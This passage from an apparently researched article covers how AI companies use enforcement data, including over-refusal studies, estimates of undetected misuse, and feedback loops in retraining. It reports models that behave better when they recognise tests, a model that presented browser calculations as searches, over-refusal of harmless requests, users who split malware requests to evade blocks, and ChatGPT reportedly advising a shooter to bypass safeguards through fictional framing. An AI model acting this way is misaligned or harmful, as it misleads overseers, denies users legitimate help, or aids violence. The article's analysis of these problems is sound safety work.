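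This is direct evidence that OpenAI retrained its main model after measuring failures in real traffic. It doesn't show that flagged conversations became training examples. The clinicians wrote ideal replies to "mental health-related prompts", but OpenAI could have taken those prompts from users or written them itself.

### Tests built from production conversations

OpenAI's system cards now include Production Benchmarks, sets of difficult conversations representative of examples from real use. The company introduced them because its models had nearly perfect scores on several older tests. For GPT-6 Astra, it chose cases that existing models did not yet handle well and ran the tests without its outside safeguards, so the scores measure the main model alone. Astra performed as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmarks are evidence that OpenAI tests its models on such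 conversations, not that it trains on them.

According to the same system card, OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks using prompts produced by automated attackers. Half the prompts in its tests of known jailbreaks came from a different attacker, which had produced none of the training data. This serves the same purpose as splitting flagged conversations by account.

Tests built from past failures are poor predictors of how often a new model will fail. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared such tests with a method that uses ordinary traffic in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply from each and had the new model write another. They then graded the new replies for problems such as forbidden sexual content or lying about using a tool. After the model's release, they repeated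 the measurement on real traffic to check the predictions.

In 13 comparisons, the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by at least half between one model and the next. The replayed conversations correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of these, and the tests built from past failures did so in seven, about as good as chance. The sample is small, but the result makes sense. Tests built from past failures can show whether engineers have fixed those failures, but they include few situations in which only the new model goes wrong.

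Replaying traffic predicted how common each problem would be in GPT-5.4 about as well overall as assuming the rates would stay the same as with the previous model. It was better mainly when rates changed a lot. In one case, it greatly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, predicting 1.7 times per 100,000 replies when the true figure was 35.2.

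OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that replay tests can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Conversations about weapons may well be that rare, so companies still need tests made from flagged cases and deliberate attacks. The replay tests also leave out business customers and anyone who has opted out of training.

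Real conversations are also harder for models to recognise as tests, which matters because models can often tell when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% it labelled in real traffic, but it identified almost all the examples in some traditional, mostly artificial test sets. Unaltered prompts from enforcement files are probably also hard to recognise, though rewriting them heavily to remove private details could make them easier to spot.

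### Why trained models refuse harmless requests

The main danger of training on flagged prompts is over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests because they look like harmful ones. The main model can learn the same kind of shortcut that a classifier learns, and refuse a request because of an innocent detail such as a mention of a locked bank account.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by removing the harmful part of each training prompt. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to get documents from the cabinet "legally and securely". Before training, a small Llama 3 model refused about 4% of these harmless versions. After training only on harmful prompts paired with refusals, it refused all the harmless versions. It also refused 96% of much looser versions, such as a question about how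 to obtain documents safely from an office.

Adding other harmless examples to the training helped, but the model still refused 71% of the closest versions and 45% of the loosest. Confirmed violations contain no permitted requests, so a company that trained on them alone would be repeating the version of the experiment that had the worst results.

Models in use vary widely in how often they refuse harmless prompts and give unsafe answers to harmful ones. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 models whose weights anyone can download, most of them older and smaller than today's leading models. On one set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, refusal rates ranged from 0.26% to 40.7%. The model with the highest rate, Airavata, still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of harmful prompts. Qwen 2.5 refused 0.8% of the harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers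 to 0.16% of the harmful ones.

Across the 21 models, how often a model refused harmless prompts was almost unrelated to how well it resisted harmful ones. Frequent refusals are therefore no evidence that a model is safe. But these models came from different developers, and a developer retraining its own model may still face a trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests in Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones.

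Over-refusal can also affect some groups more than others. Llama 3.1 refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. An earlier Llama 3 model once refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. Hate speech often mentions such groups, so a company training on flagged hate speech should check separately whether the model refuses harmless prompts that mention them.

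The labs report lower rates of over-refusal for their newer models. Anthropic found "very low rates of over-refusal" for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in areas such as user wellbeing, and among the lowest rates of any recent model for Opus 5. These tests measure only the model's own replies and don't count requests that Fable 5's classifiers blocked. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than earlier models and is less likely to refuse harmless ones or add unnecessary warnings. The labs chose these tests, so the tests may not include the requests users complain about most often.

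### Matched harmless examples

The obvious remedy is to pair harmful prompts with harmless ones that share their wording, and train the model to answer the harmless ones. Xue and colleagues made 248 such examples by removing the harmful parts of their training prompts. They compared these with about 22,000 general examples that had no particular connection to the harmful prompts. The results for the Llama 3 model were:

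| Training | Harmless look-alikes refused | Everyday requests refused | Maths questions refused | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 5% | 0% | 86% |
| Harmful prompts and general examples | almost 100% | 57% | 96% | 1% |
| Harmful prompts and matched examples | 59% | 21% | 1% | 8% |

The matched examples worked far better even though there were only about a ninetieth as many. They also had to match closely, because with looser versions the model refused more than half of everyday requests.

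Dismissed flags and some successful appeals already give enforcement teams good material for this. Engineers can add artificial examples by rewriting confirmed violations, as Xue and colleagues did. The phishing request might become a request for a notice that tells customers about a locked account and advises them to open the bank's own app.

Matched examples don't solve the problem, though. The model still refused 59% of the harmless look-alikes, more than three times as many as before training. It also failed to refuse 8% of the harmful requests, compared with 1% after training on general examples. That rate rose to 25% when the researchers used reinforcement learning instead of example replies. They counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which could miss a partial refusal. They also used small models, and the Llama 3 model's safety training had already been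 removed, so the exact rates may not apply to a leading lab's model.

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, explain why correct labels may not be enough. They define a model's preference for refusing a harmless prompt as

m = log p(refusal) − log p(helpful reply)

where p is the probability the model gives to each reply. Every training example pushes the weights in some direction. In an older Llama 2 model, the harmful examples all pushed in much the same direction, so their effects added up. The harmless look-alikes pushed in more varied directions. The combined push from the harmful examples was also closer to the one that would teach the model to refuse the look-alikes than to the one that would teach it to answer them. A training step on harmful prompts could therefore increase m for a harmless prompt, even though engineers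 had labelled both correctly.

The researchers also found that the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts were easy to tell apart in some middle layers but overlapped more in later ones. Their fix changes the training method as well as the data. It removes the part of each look-alike's influence on the model that lies along the main directions of the harmful examples, and trains the model to keep its representations of the two kinds of prompt further apart. This reduced over-refusal by up to 14% more than the next best method, with little change in safety. Engineers who use ordinary training can't assume that adding more correctly labelled pairs will have the same effect, and need to test the model on new look-alikes after each round.

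## Estimating the misuse that is never detected

Engineers who retrain a classifier or the main model start from misuse that somebody caught. They have no labels for misuse that nobody noticed, so they can't train on those cases or test against them. This gap matters more because some kinds of misuse are much easier to detect than others, so the detected cases differ from the rest and introduce selection bias.

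### A high score on the wrong cases

Suppose fraudsters use a chatbot for 2,000 phishing attempts in a month. In 1,000 of them, the user openly asks for an email that poses as a bank and collects passwords. In the other 1,000, the user claims to work for the bank and asks for a routine customer notice with a blank where the link will go. The company detects 80% of the open attempts and 5% of the disguised ones. Its labelled set therefore holds 800 open attempts (94% of the set) and 50 disguised ones.

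Engineers then train a new classifier that catches 95% of open attempts and 10% of disguised ones, whether or not the old system detected them.

| | Open | Disguised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Attempts in the labelled set | 800 | 50 | 850 |
| Labelled attempts the new classifier catches | 760 | 5 | 765 |
| All attempts the new classifier catches | 950 | 100 | 1,050 |

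The new classifier's recall is 90% on the labelled set (765 of 850) but 52.5% on all attempts (1,050 of 2,000). More accurate labelling wouldn't reduce this difference, since every label in the set is already correct.

The labelled set can also lead engineers to pick the worse of two classifiers. A rival that caught 85% of open attempts and 60% of disguised ones would score lower than the first classifier on the labelled set, at 84%, even though its true recall of 72.5% would be higher. The old system would beat both with a perfect score, because the set contains only what it detected, even though it found just 42.5% of the attempts. If the company takes its next labels from the classifier it picked, the bias can grow with each round.

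Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, describe the same difficulty in bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge released that defendant. Testing a prediction model on released defendants therefore means testing it on people judges already considered fairly safe. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on diagnosing heart disease, medical researchers have studied a closely related problem, verification bias, since at least 1983. If only patients who look ill get the definitive test, a quicker test may seem to detect a larger share of cases than it does. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, attributes the problem to evaluation data "collected under the very decision system we seek to improve".

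Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a remedy called contraction, which uses differences in leniency between judges. The most lenient judge releases the most people, so researchers know the outcome in most of that judge's cases and can work out what would have happened if a model had detained more of those people. Something similar might work for reviewers who differ in how many flags they open. It wouldn't cover the 1,150 phishing attempts that nobody flagged, because even the most thorough reviewer never sees them.

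An AI company can read a conversation that nobody flagged, as long as it kept the text and its terms allow a reviewer to open it. This gives it an advantage over a court, which can't find out what a detained defendant would have done if released.

### Weighting the cases that were caught

If the company knew its detection rates, it could correct the labelled set by giving each case a weight of one divided by the detection rate for that kind of misuse. An open attempt would count as 1.25 cases and a disguised one as 20. The 850 labelled cases would then represent 1,000 attempts of each kind, and the new classifier's weighted recall would equal its true recall of 52.5%.

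But the company can't work out the detection rates from flagged data. Fifty detected attempts might be 5% of 1,000 or 50% of 100, and the labelled set would look the same either way. If the company guessed that it detects 10% of disguised attempts, it would calculate a recall of 67%.

The method also assumes that detected cases resemble undetected ones of the same kind. The company may have caught the 50 clumsiest disguises. If the new classifier catches 5 of those 50 but none of the other 950, its true recall is about 48%, and no weight based on the detection rate would reveal this.

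A third condition is that every case had some chance of being detected. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) calls this condition "rarely reasonable" for selective labels, because people decide some kinds of cases the same way every time. If a company never detects a certain kind of phishing, its labelled set contains no examples of it to weight.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a single estimate under formal versions of the last two conditions. If the decision-makers had information that isn't in the data, it gives only a range, and only for some measures of error. The range can be very wide. Even if the company knew that there were 2,000 phishing attempts, it could say only that the new classifier's recall was between 38% and 96%, depending on how many of the 1,150 unlabelled attempts the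 classifier would catch.

A company can measure its detection rate directly by planting cases of misuse. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper on computer-checked mathematics, describes software engineering experiments that used this method. Professionals inspected documents containing 15 to 29 defects that the researchers had put back in, so the true number was known. An AI company could have testers make 200 disguised phishing attempts from ordinary-looking accounts without telling the enforcement team.

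If the system detected 10 of the 200 test attempts, the estimated detection rate would be 5%. The 95% interval, a range calculated so that it contains the true value in about 95 of 100 such tests, would run from 2.4% to 9%. The 50 disguised attempts in the labelled set would then imply a total of between about 560 and 2,100. This rough estimate depends on the testers behaving like real fraudsters, and it covers only the disguises they think of.

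### Reading a random sample

An estimate from a random audit doesn't depend on detection rates, because the conversations to be read are chosen by chance. Suppose the 2,000 phishing attempts were spread over 20 million conversations, a prevalence of 1 in 10,000. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about 10 attempts, too few for a precise estimate. If reviewers found 10, the 95% interval would run from about 5 to 18, which implies a total of between roughly 1,000 and 3,700 attempts.

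Even the low end of that range is above the 850 that the company detected, so the sample would establish that the enforcement records are incomplete. It would be much less useful for judging the new classifier. If the classifier caught 5 of the 10, its recall could be anywhere from 19% to 81%. This interval excludes the 90% measured on the labelled set, but it is too wide to show whether the classifier catches most of the misuse. If the sample contained no examples of some other kind of misuse, there could still be around 600 cases of it in the month's traffic.

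A larger sample gives a narrower range. One million conversations would contain about 100 attempts, with an interval of roughly 81 to 122. At two minutes per conversation, people would need over 33,000 hours to read this sample and 3,300 hours to read the smaller one. A language model therefore has to do most of the reading, and at this prevalence the conversations it flags by mistake can easily outnumber the real attempts.

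Suppose the model recognises 90% of real attempts and wrongly marks 0.1% of permitted conversations. In a sample of 100,000 it would mark about 109, of which 9 were real. Dobi and colleagues, who built Pinterest's measurement system, give a standard correction for this:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Here *r* is the model's recall and *f* its false positive rate. With a measured prevalence of 0.109%, the formula gives the correct 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. But if the company believed that *f* was 0.09% when it was really 0.1%, the estimate would double. If it believed 0.11%, the estimate would fall below zero. For misuse this rare, it is safer to have people read the 109 marked conversations, which would take less than four hours. These readers would remove the false positives but would not find the attempt the model missed, and the model is most likely to miss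 disguised attempts.

Pinterest sends a random part of its daily sample to human reviewers to estimate the model's errors on the same mix of content. When the measured rate suddenly rises, the company labels the same items again and has experts check the ones that affected the result most. It is especially suspicious of rises because labelling errors tend to push up estimates of rare violations.

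Pinterest's use of risk scores to choose its sample, described earlier, gives every item some chance of selection, a condition that weighted enforcement data usually fails. When Dobi and colleagues simulated worse risk scores, the share of violations in the sample fell from 1.9% to 0.8% and the interval became 63% wider, but the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average. So a company can use its existing classifier to choose an audit sample even if that classifier is poor. But the classifier is unlikely to help much with disguised attempts, which would get low scores and rarely enter the sample.

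Counts of detected or reported cases are no substitute for measuring prevalence. At Pinterest, measured prevalence was only weakly correlated with confirmed user reports. A rising count, such as the number of child-safety reports a company files, may reflect more misuse or better detection.

### Comparing two detectors

Biologists count animals they can't see by catching some, tagging and releasing them, then catching another group and checking how many have tags. This method is called capture-recapture. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) gives its simplest version and mentions that researchers have also used it to count faults in software.

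A company could use two detectors in place of the two catches. Consider only the 1,000 open phishing attempts for now. The classifier finds 800 of them. A separate tool that checks web addresses finds 300, and 240 of these are also among the classifier's 800. The classifier has therefore caught 80% of what the tool found. If it caught 80% of all the open attempts too, the total is

(800 × 300) / 240 = 1,000

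Together the two detectors found 860 attempts, so 140 escaped both. The company gets this estimate without reading a random sample.

The calculation assumes that the detectors are independent, so that an attempt found by one is no more likely to be found by the other. This assumption fails once the disguised attempts are included. Suppose the classifier finds 50 of those and the web-address tool finds 20, with one in common. The tool finds few because most disguised attempts contain no address. The detectors have now found 850 and 320 attempts, with 241 in common, and the formula gives about 1,130, but the true total is 2,000. Both detectors are more likely to find open attempts, so they overlap more than independent detectors would, and the estimate is too low.

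Estimating the disguised attempts separately gives the correct figure of 1,000, but only by luck. If the detectors had two of these cases in common instead of one, the estimate would be 500, and with none in common it could not be calculated.

The estimate can also be too high. The paper on computer-checked mathematics mentions an earlier study that searched for citations by label and by name. Authors tend to use one or the other, so the two searches had little overlap and the estimate was inflated. Enforcement can have a similar effect. If the company bans users as soon as the classifier flags them, the web-address tool may never check their later messages. If the tool therefore misses half of the 240 open attempts that both detectors would have found, it finds 180 in total, 120 of which the classifier also finds, and the estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,200. To avoid this, the company can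 run both detectors on the same stored conversations.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method on a related problem, counting AI agents' actions that were missing from logs. In the main live test, the software that forwarded the logs was repeatedly shut down and restarted, while a separate ledger held the true count. The 95% interval contained that count in 269 of 277 runs (97%). Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of data problems, and if those count as failures, the success rate falls to 90%.

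The result depended on a different kind of record, which showed what the agents had changed by the end of the session. With only the two logs of the agents' activity, the interval contained the true count in 10 of the 277 runs. In a simulation, Theodoro also made the logs lose 20% more of the actions that the end-of-session record couldn't capture. The interval then contained the true count only 19% of the time, but it was barely wider than before, so nothing in the output indicated that it was wrong.

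Two phishing classifiers trained on the same labelled set are likely to miss the same disguises. A company that compares their detections to estimate how much phishing goes undetected should therefore treat the result as a minimum. Information from outside the conversations, such as a victim's complaint or a tip from another company, makes a better second detector.

### Comparing flags by topic

Anthropic published a direct comparison between its classifiers' flags and a separate judgment of the same traffic in *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). The paper describes a system that uses Claude to summarise conversations, groups similar ones and gives each group a title. The system can reveal kinds of use nobody thought to look for, and it was cheap even in 2024, at about $49 for 100,000 conversations.

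To check the classifiers, the team took a random sample of conversations from Anthropic's chat app, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave each one a concern score from 1 to 5. The team then compared each topic group's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 would mean the two measures rose and fell together perfectly.

The disagreements were more useful than the average. The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit content, although Anthropic's policy prohibited them. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a group about uncensored novels with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They flagged too many conversations in other groups, including those about job applications, security-related programming questions, and the combat statistics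 of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

Some conversations in each group may have been permitted, so these percentages don't measure recall. The team treated the concern score as the correct answer after finding it reliable in tests, but Anthropic also builds its classifiers from versions of Claude. The score and the classifiers could therefore share blind spots and agree when both are wrong.

Averages over a topic can also hide rare misuse. Suppose the 1,000 disguised phishing attempts were in a group of 100,000 requests for customer notices. Even if every attempt got the highest concern score, 5, and every other request got the lowest, 1, the group's average would be only 1.04. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't find an isolated case of extreme misuse or prove that a pattern is absent. It works best for misuse common enough to form its own group. Companies can then use it to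 decide which topics to sample more heavily.

### What detection is likely to miss

Misuse is easiest to overlook when a user splits the work into harmless-looking parts across conversations or accounts. Clio found a large group of accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's policy, but an investigation established that the accounts were being used together to abuse the service, and Anthropic removed them. Auditing conversations one at a time would have missed this abuse, however large the sample.

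Misuse split between companies is even harder to detect. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of an operation, and gives the example of a Chinese influence operator. If one company's model writes a fake bank notice and another's builds the web page, each company sees a request that could be legitimate. Two detectors inside the same company wouldn't help, because neither can see the request made to the other company.

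Classifiers probably also miss more misuse in languages for which a company has few labelled examples and few reviewers, though there is less published evidence for this. The translations that Anthropic's classifiers missed suggest that a change of language can affect detection, but Tamkin and colleagues don't report recall separately for each language. A company could measure the difference by drawing a separate audit sample for each language, since a sample of all traffic would contain too few conversations in less common languages.

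Both classifiers and audits can miss misuse that looks like ordinary professional work, such as a request for a phishing drill, because the text may not reveal who is asking. If a reviewer who reads only the conversation marks a disguised attempt as permitted, the audit will underestimate the prevalence of misuse, as classifier flags do.

Some traffic never reaches the company's detectors or can't be audited later. Tamkin and colleagues left business customers out of their published results. Anthropic also ran Clio on some API traffic for safety investigations, but it excluded certain accounts with zero data retention. A developer that lets people download a model's weights normally can't see what they do with the model on their own computers. An estimate of prevalence therefore applies only to the traffic the company sampled from, and people planning serious misuse have a reason to go elsewhere.

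### Evidence from outside

AI companies learn of some misuse from outsiders. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network of ChatGPT accounts, very likely based in Cambodia, that the company began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. The network ran investment, romance and gambling scams and impersonated law enforcement agencies. It used ChatGPT to create fake identities, forge documents and translate messages to victims. Judging by their own messages, the scammers may have contacted hundreds of people.

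Much of the network's other activity looked like office work. Users drafted internal announcements, translated messages between staff and kept records of salary deductions and fines. Some of those records suggested that the workers might be victims of trafficking. A scam classifier might reasonably not flag an individual staff notice, but the same notice could help an investigator who already knew what the network did.

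OpenAI doesn't say whether its own systems had flagged any of these accounts before WhatsApp's lead, which would be the most useful fact for estimating detection. If a company received leads about 40 scam networks in a year and had already flagged 10 of them, its detection rate for such networks would be about 25%, with an interval of roughly 13% to 41%. This estimate uses the same reasoning as the one with two detectors and has the same weakness. WhatsApp can give leads only about scams it notices, and if those are also the easiest for an AI company to notice, the true detection rate is lower.

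The shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, involved an account that OpenAI had detected and another that it hadn't identified. On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people and then herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that systems that scan for misuse had detected her ChatGPT account the previous June. OpenAI sent the account to human reviewers and banned it, but didn't tell the police. In a letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president for global policy, wrote that OpenAI had not found credible and imminent planning that met its threshold for a referral, but that it would have referred the account under its newer rules.

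Van Rootselaar also had a second account. According to O'Leary, OpenAI found it only after her name became public, despite having a system meant to recognise banned users who return. AP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reported that the company then shared the account with law enforcement. OpenAI promised to strengthen its system for recognising returning users and to periodically reassess the thresholds its automated systems use for violent activity.

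OpenAI had already found the account it decided not to report to the police, so a more sensitive classifier wouldn't have changed that decision. Only the second account matters for estimating missed misuse. Before the shooting, OpenAI's records would have contained a flag, a review and a ban, which looks like successful enforcement. Recall calculated from those records would have included the banned account as a success and omitted the second one.

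It isn't clear from OpenAI's letter whether the second account's conversations broke the rules or whether a classifier had flagged any of them. If a classifier had flagged some, the failure was in linking the accounts or following up the flags. If they broke the rules without being flagged, the classifiers missed them too. Court records may help settle this. Survivors, witnesses and the provincial government are suing OpenAI for negligence. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that a California judge ordered most of the chat logs released on December 8, but exempted conversations about weapons and explosives. The article also cites a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical.

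One case isn't enough to estimate a detection rate, and this one came to light only because the crime was exceptionally serious. Whenever police, courts or journalists identify someone who used a company's model to cause harm, the company could look for all of that person's accounts and record whether it had detected each one before the name became public. The resulting rate would still leave out offenders nobody identifies, who may well include careful phishers.

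## Finding and breaking feedback loops

Enforcement records can get worse over time even if every reviewer works carefully, because the systems a company trains on those records also determine what gets recorded next. The disguised phishing attempts were one example, since a new classifier has little chance to learn about requests that the old one missed. Four feedback loops are likely to affect enforcement data. A classifier can learn from its own flags, reviewers can focus on the places where they found violations before, users can adapt to enforcement, and a model's refusals can leave later versions without examples of harmful replies to avoid.

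### When retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that change what they predict. A bank that considers a borrower risky, for example, may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. In their theory, deploying a model θ produces a set of data D(θ), and each retraining picks the model that does best on the data its predecessor produced:

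next θ = the model with the lowest average error on D(current θ)

Retraining has settled once it returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this will happen, wherever the process starts, if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is how far the data can shift for a given change in the model, β is how strongly training responds to a shift in the data, and γ is how steeply the error curves upward around the best model. Each round multiplies the distance from the final model by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is 0.5, ten rounds remove more than 99.9% of the distance.

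If the data change too much in response to the model, retraining may go back and forth forever. In one of the paper's examples, a model predicts a single number, and the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. Retraining makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0, although always predicting one half would do better. Enforcement could alternate in the same way. A strict classifier drives phishers off, the next month's logs contain little phishing, engineers loosen the classifier to help ordinary users, and the phishers return.

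A classifier that stops changing isn't necessarily good, either. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, compare settled models to echo chambers, because the data a settled model produces never contradict it. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives the example of a model that predicts a student will do poorly on an exam, which leads the student to stop studying and do poorly. The paper also constructs cases in which the settled model is arbitrarily worse than the best one.

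The guarantee that retraining settles covers only models whose error is strongly convex, or roughly, shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. A large language model's error doesn't have that shape, so the guarantee doesn't cover a classifier built from one. Engineers can use the theory to identify what might go wrong, but they have to measure whether it does.

### A classifier trained on its own flags

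Suppose engineers train a new classifier on the old one's decisions, labeling every flagged conversation a violation and every other conversation permitted. The new classifier learns to copy the old one, including its mistakes. If the old one flagged banks' genuine notices about locked accounts, the new one learns that such notices are phishing.

Labels from reviewers who decide independently can correct this, even if they are a minority. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses language models that repeatedly train on a mixture of real text and text written by the previous version. The same arithmetic works for labels. If the classifier supplies a share λ of the labels in every round and reviewers supply the rest, then after *t* rounds

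remaining error = λ^*t* × original error

where the error is the gap between the classifier's probabilities and those the reviewers' labels would give. With λ = 1, the error never shrinks. With λ = 0.9, about 35% of it remains after ten rounds.

The error shrinks much more slowly if the company keeps all its old labels. Suppose each round adds as many labels as the original set contained, and reviewers again supply a tenth of the additions. About 81% of the error then remains after ten rounds, according to Hardt's formula for this case. Engineers should therefore remove or recheck old unconfirmed flags instead of waiting for better labels to outnumber them.

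Hardt proves these results assuming unlimited data and perfect training, which real classifiers don't have. The results also depend on reviewers labelling every kind of conversation. If reviewers never see disguised phishing, λ is 1 for those conversations, whatever it is for the rest.

The warning sign for this loop is a classifier that agrees more and more with earlier flags but no better with reviewers on a random sample. To check for it, engineers need to know where each label came from. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) compares language models that labelled the same 1.25 million comments on news articles. Anthropic's Haiku labelled 22.3% of them toxic, while Qwen, an open model, labelled 57% toxic. Based on the models' published error rates, the share would be about 8% by the reference labels. A company that switched from Haiku to Qwen could see measured toxicity more than double without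 any change in what people wrote.

### Review effort that follows past finds

A company that finds a lot of fraud may assign more reviewers to fraud, who then find more of it. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses the same problem in software that directs police patrols.

The model uses an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two neighbourhoods. Each day someone draws a ball, the police visit the matching neighbourhood, and the ball goes back. If the police discover a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in too. The share of red balls is both the model's estimate of the red neighbourhood's share of crime and the chance that police will go there next.

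If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, each one's long-run share of patrols depends on chance and on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start, so the model never learns that the rates are equal. The result is worse if the rates are 10% and 11%, because all patrols eventually go to the neighbourhood with 11%, as Ensign and colleagues prove.

Their correction is to draw a second ball after each discovery and add the new ball only if the two colours differ. If 90% of patrols go to one neighbourhood, this discards 90% of the discoveries made there and 10% of those made in the other. On average, this is equivalent to giving each discovery less weight the more often police visit its neighbourhood, much like the weighting by detection rate described earlier.

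The team tested this with figures from Oakland, California. For the two areas with the most recorded incidents, patrols that followed the true rates would have gone to the busier one 56.7% of the time. The ordinary urn eventually sent every patrol there, while the corrected one came close to the right share. Including crimes that residents reported, which don't depend on patrols, reduced the error but didn't remove it. The correction also worked on PredPol, a commercial policing program, without any change to the program, though the estimates stayed noisy.

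A simplified version for enforcement can leave out the urn. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 conversations per round, and 6% of conversations in the fraud category and 5% in the malware category are violations. Reviewers split the first round equally between the two categories, then divide each later round according to how many violations they found in each category the round before.

| Rounds completed | Effort on fraud | Fraud finds | Malware finds | Effort on fraud if finds are divided by effort |
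|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30 | 25 | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 33 | 23 | 55% |
| 5 | 71% | 43 | 14 | 55% |
| 10 | 86% | 52 | 7 | 55% |
| 20 | 97% | 58 | 1 | 55% |

Reviewers start with equal effort on fraud and malware, and find violations at rates of 6% and 5%. If each round's effort is split in proportion to the previous round's finds, the ratio of fraud effort to malware effort grows by a factor of 6/5 per round. After ten rounds it is about 6.2 to 1, and reviewers find more than seven times as much fraud as malware, although the true rates haven't changed. If effort is instead split in proportion to finds divided by effort, the split stays at 6 to 5, because those rates are 6% and 5% in every round.

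This loop is easy to spot if the company records how many reviews it does in each category. Finds in a category keep rising, but finds per 100 reviews stay flat. The company can break the loop by using the rate instead of the count and keeping a minimum number of reviews in every category. The minimum is needed because a rate can't be calculated without reviews and is imprecise with only a few. With 139 malware reviews, the number after ten uncorrected rounds, seven finds could come from a true rate anywhere between about 2% and 10%.

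The correction assumes that reviewers who look in a category find violations there at the true rate, which Ensign and colleagues acknowledge as a limit in policing. This assumption fails when reviewers mistake disguised phishing for permitted use, a problem that random audits share. A company may also want to depart from a 55% split, because a rare request for help with a weapon deserves more attention than its frequency would justify.

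### Users who adapt to enforcement

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter adds up the evidence of spam from the words in an email and blocks the email if the total is too high. The spammer knows how the filter works and can add innocent words to lower the total. Each added word reduces the spammer's utility by 1 and getting an email through increases it by 20, so adding more than 20 words is not worthwhile.

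In the researchers' collection of 481 spam emails, an ordinary filter missed 94, and all 481 once the spammer added words. The researchers then built a filter that considered which original messages the spammer might have disguised to produce each email. The new filter missed 93 spam emails and blocked no legitimate ones, while the ordinary filter blocked two.

When the game continued for more rounds, it never settled. Words the spammer had added became evidence of spam, so the spammer dropped them. The next filter, trained on the latest emails, stopped treating those words as suspicious, and the spammer could use them again. Confirmed examples of old tricks are therefore worth keeping in the training data, unlike old unconfirmed flags.

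Dalvi and colleagues prove that a much simpler version of the game always has an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. The endless cycle was found in experiments, using filters far simpler than a classifier built on a language model. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic to assume that attackers know the classifier perfectly, but they showed that an attacker can learn enough about a simple spam filter to evade it.

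People who misuse language models do something similar. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* describes Russian-speaking users who tried to get malware from ChatGPT and, after it blocked their direct requests, asked for help with the code one step at a time. But *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports that filtering didn't change how people behaved in two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. Someone who is rude to a neighbour probably has less reason to study a filter than a fraudster whose income depends on beating it.

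A sudden fall in detections just after an update, with no matching fall in complaints from victims or in violations found in the random sample, is a likely sign that users have adapted to evade detection. A growing number of requests that score just below the threshold may also be a sign. Engineers can generate variants of the new evasion method and retrain on them, as Peng and colleagues did with jailbreaks. They can also judge accounts as a whole, as Anthropic does with account summaries.

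### Innocent users who reword or leave

Ordinary users adapt too. Suppose a classifier blocks a trainee who asks what a convincing phishing email looks like. The trainee rewords the question twice, is blocked both times and gives up. The three flags in the log could easily be mistaken for an attacker testing the classifier. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) counts rephrasing as a form of negative feedback on the model's reply. Both interpretations can be correct, so engineers shouldn't treat rewording as evidence of bad intent without reading the messages.

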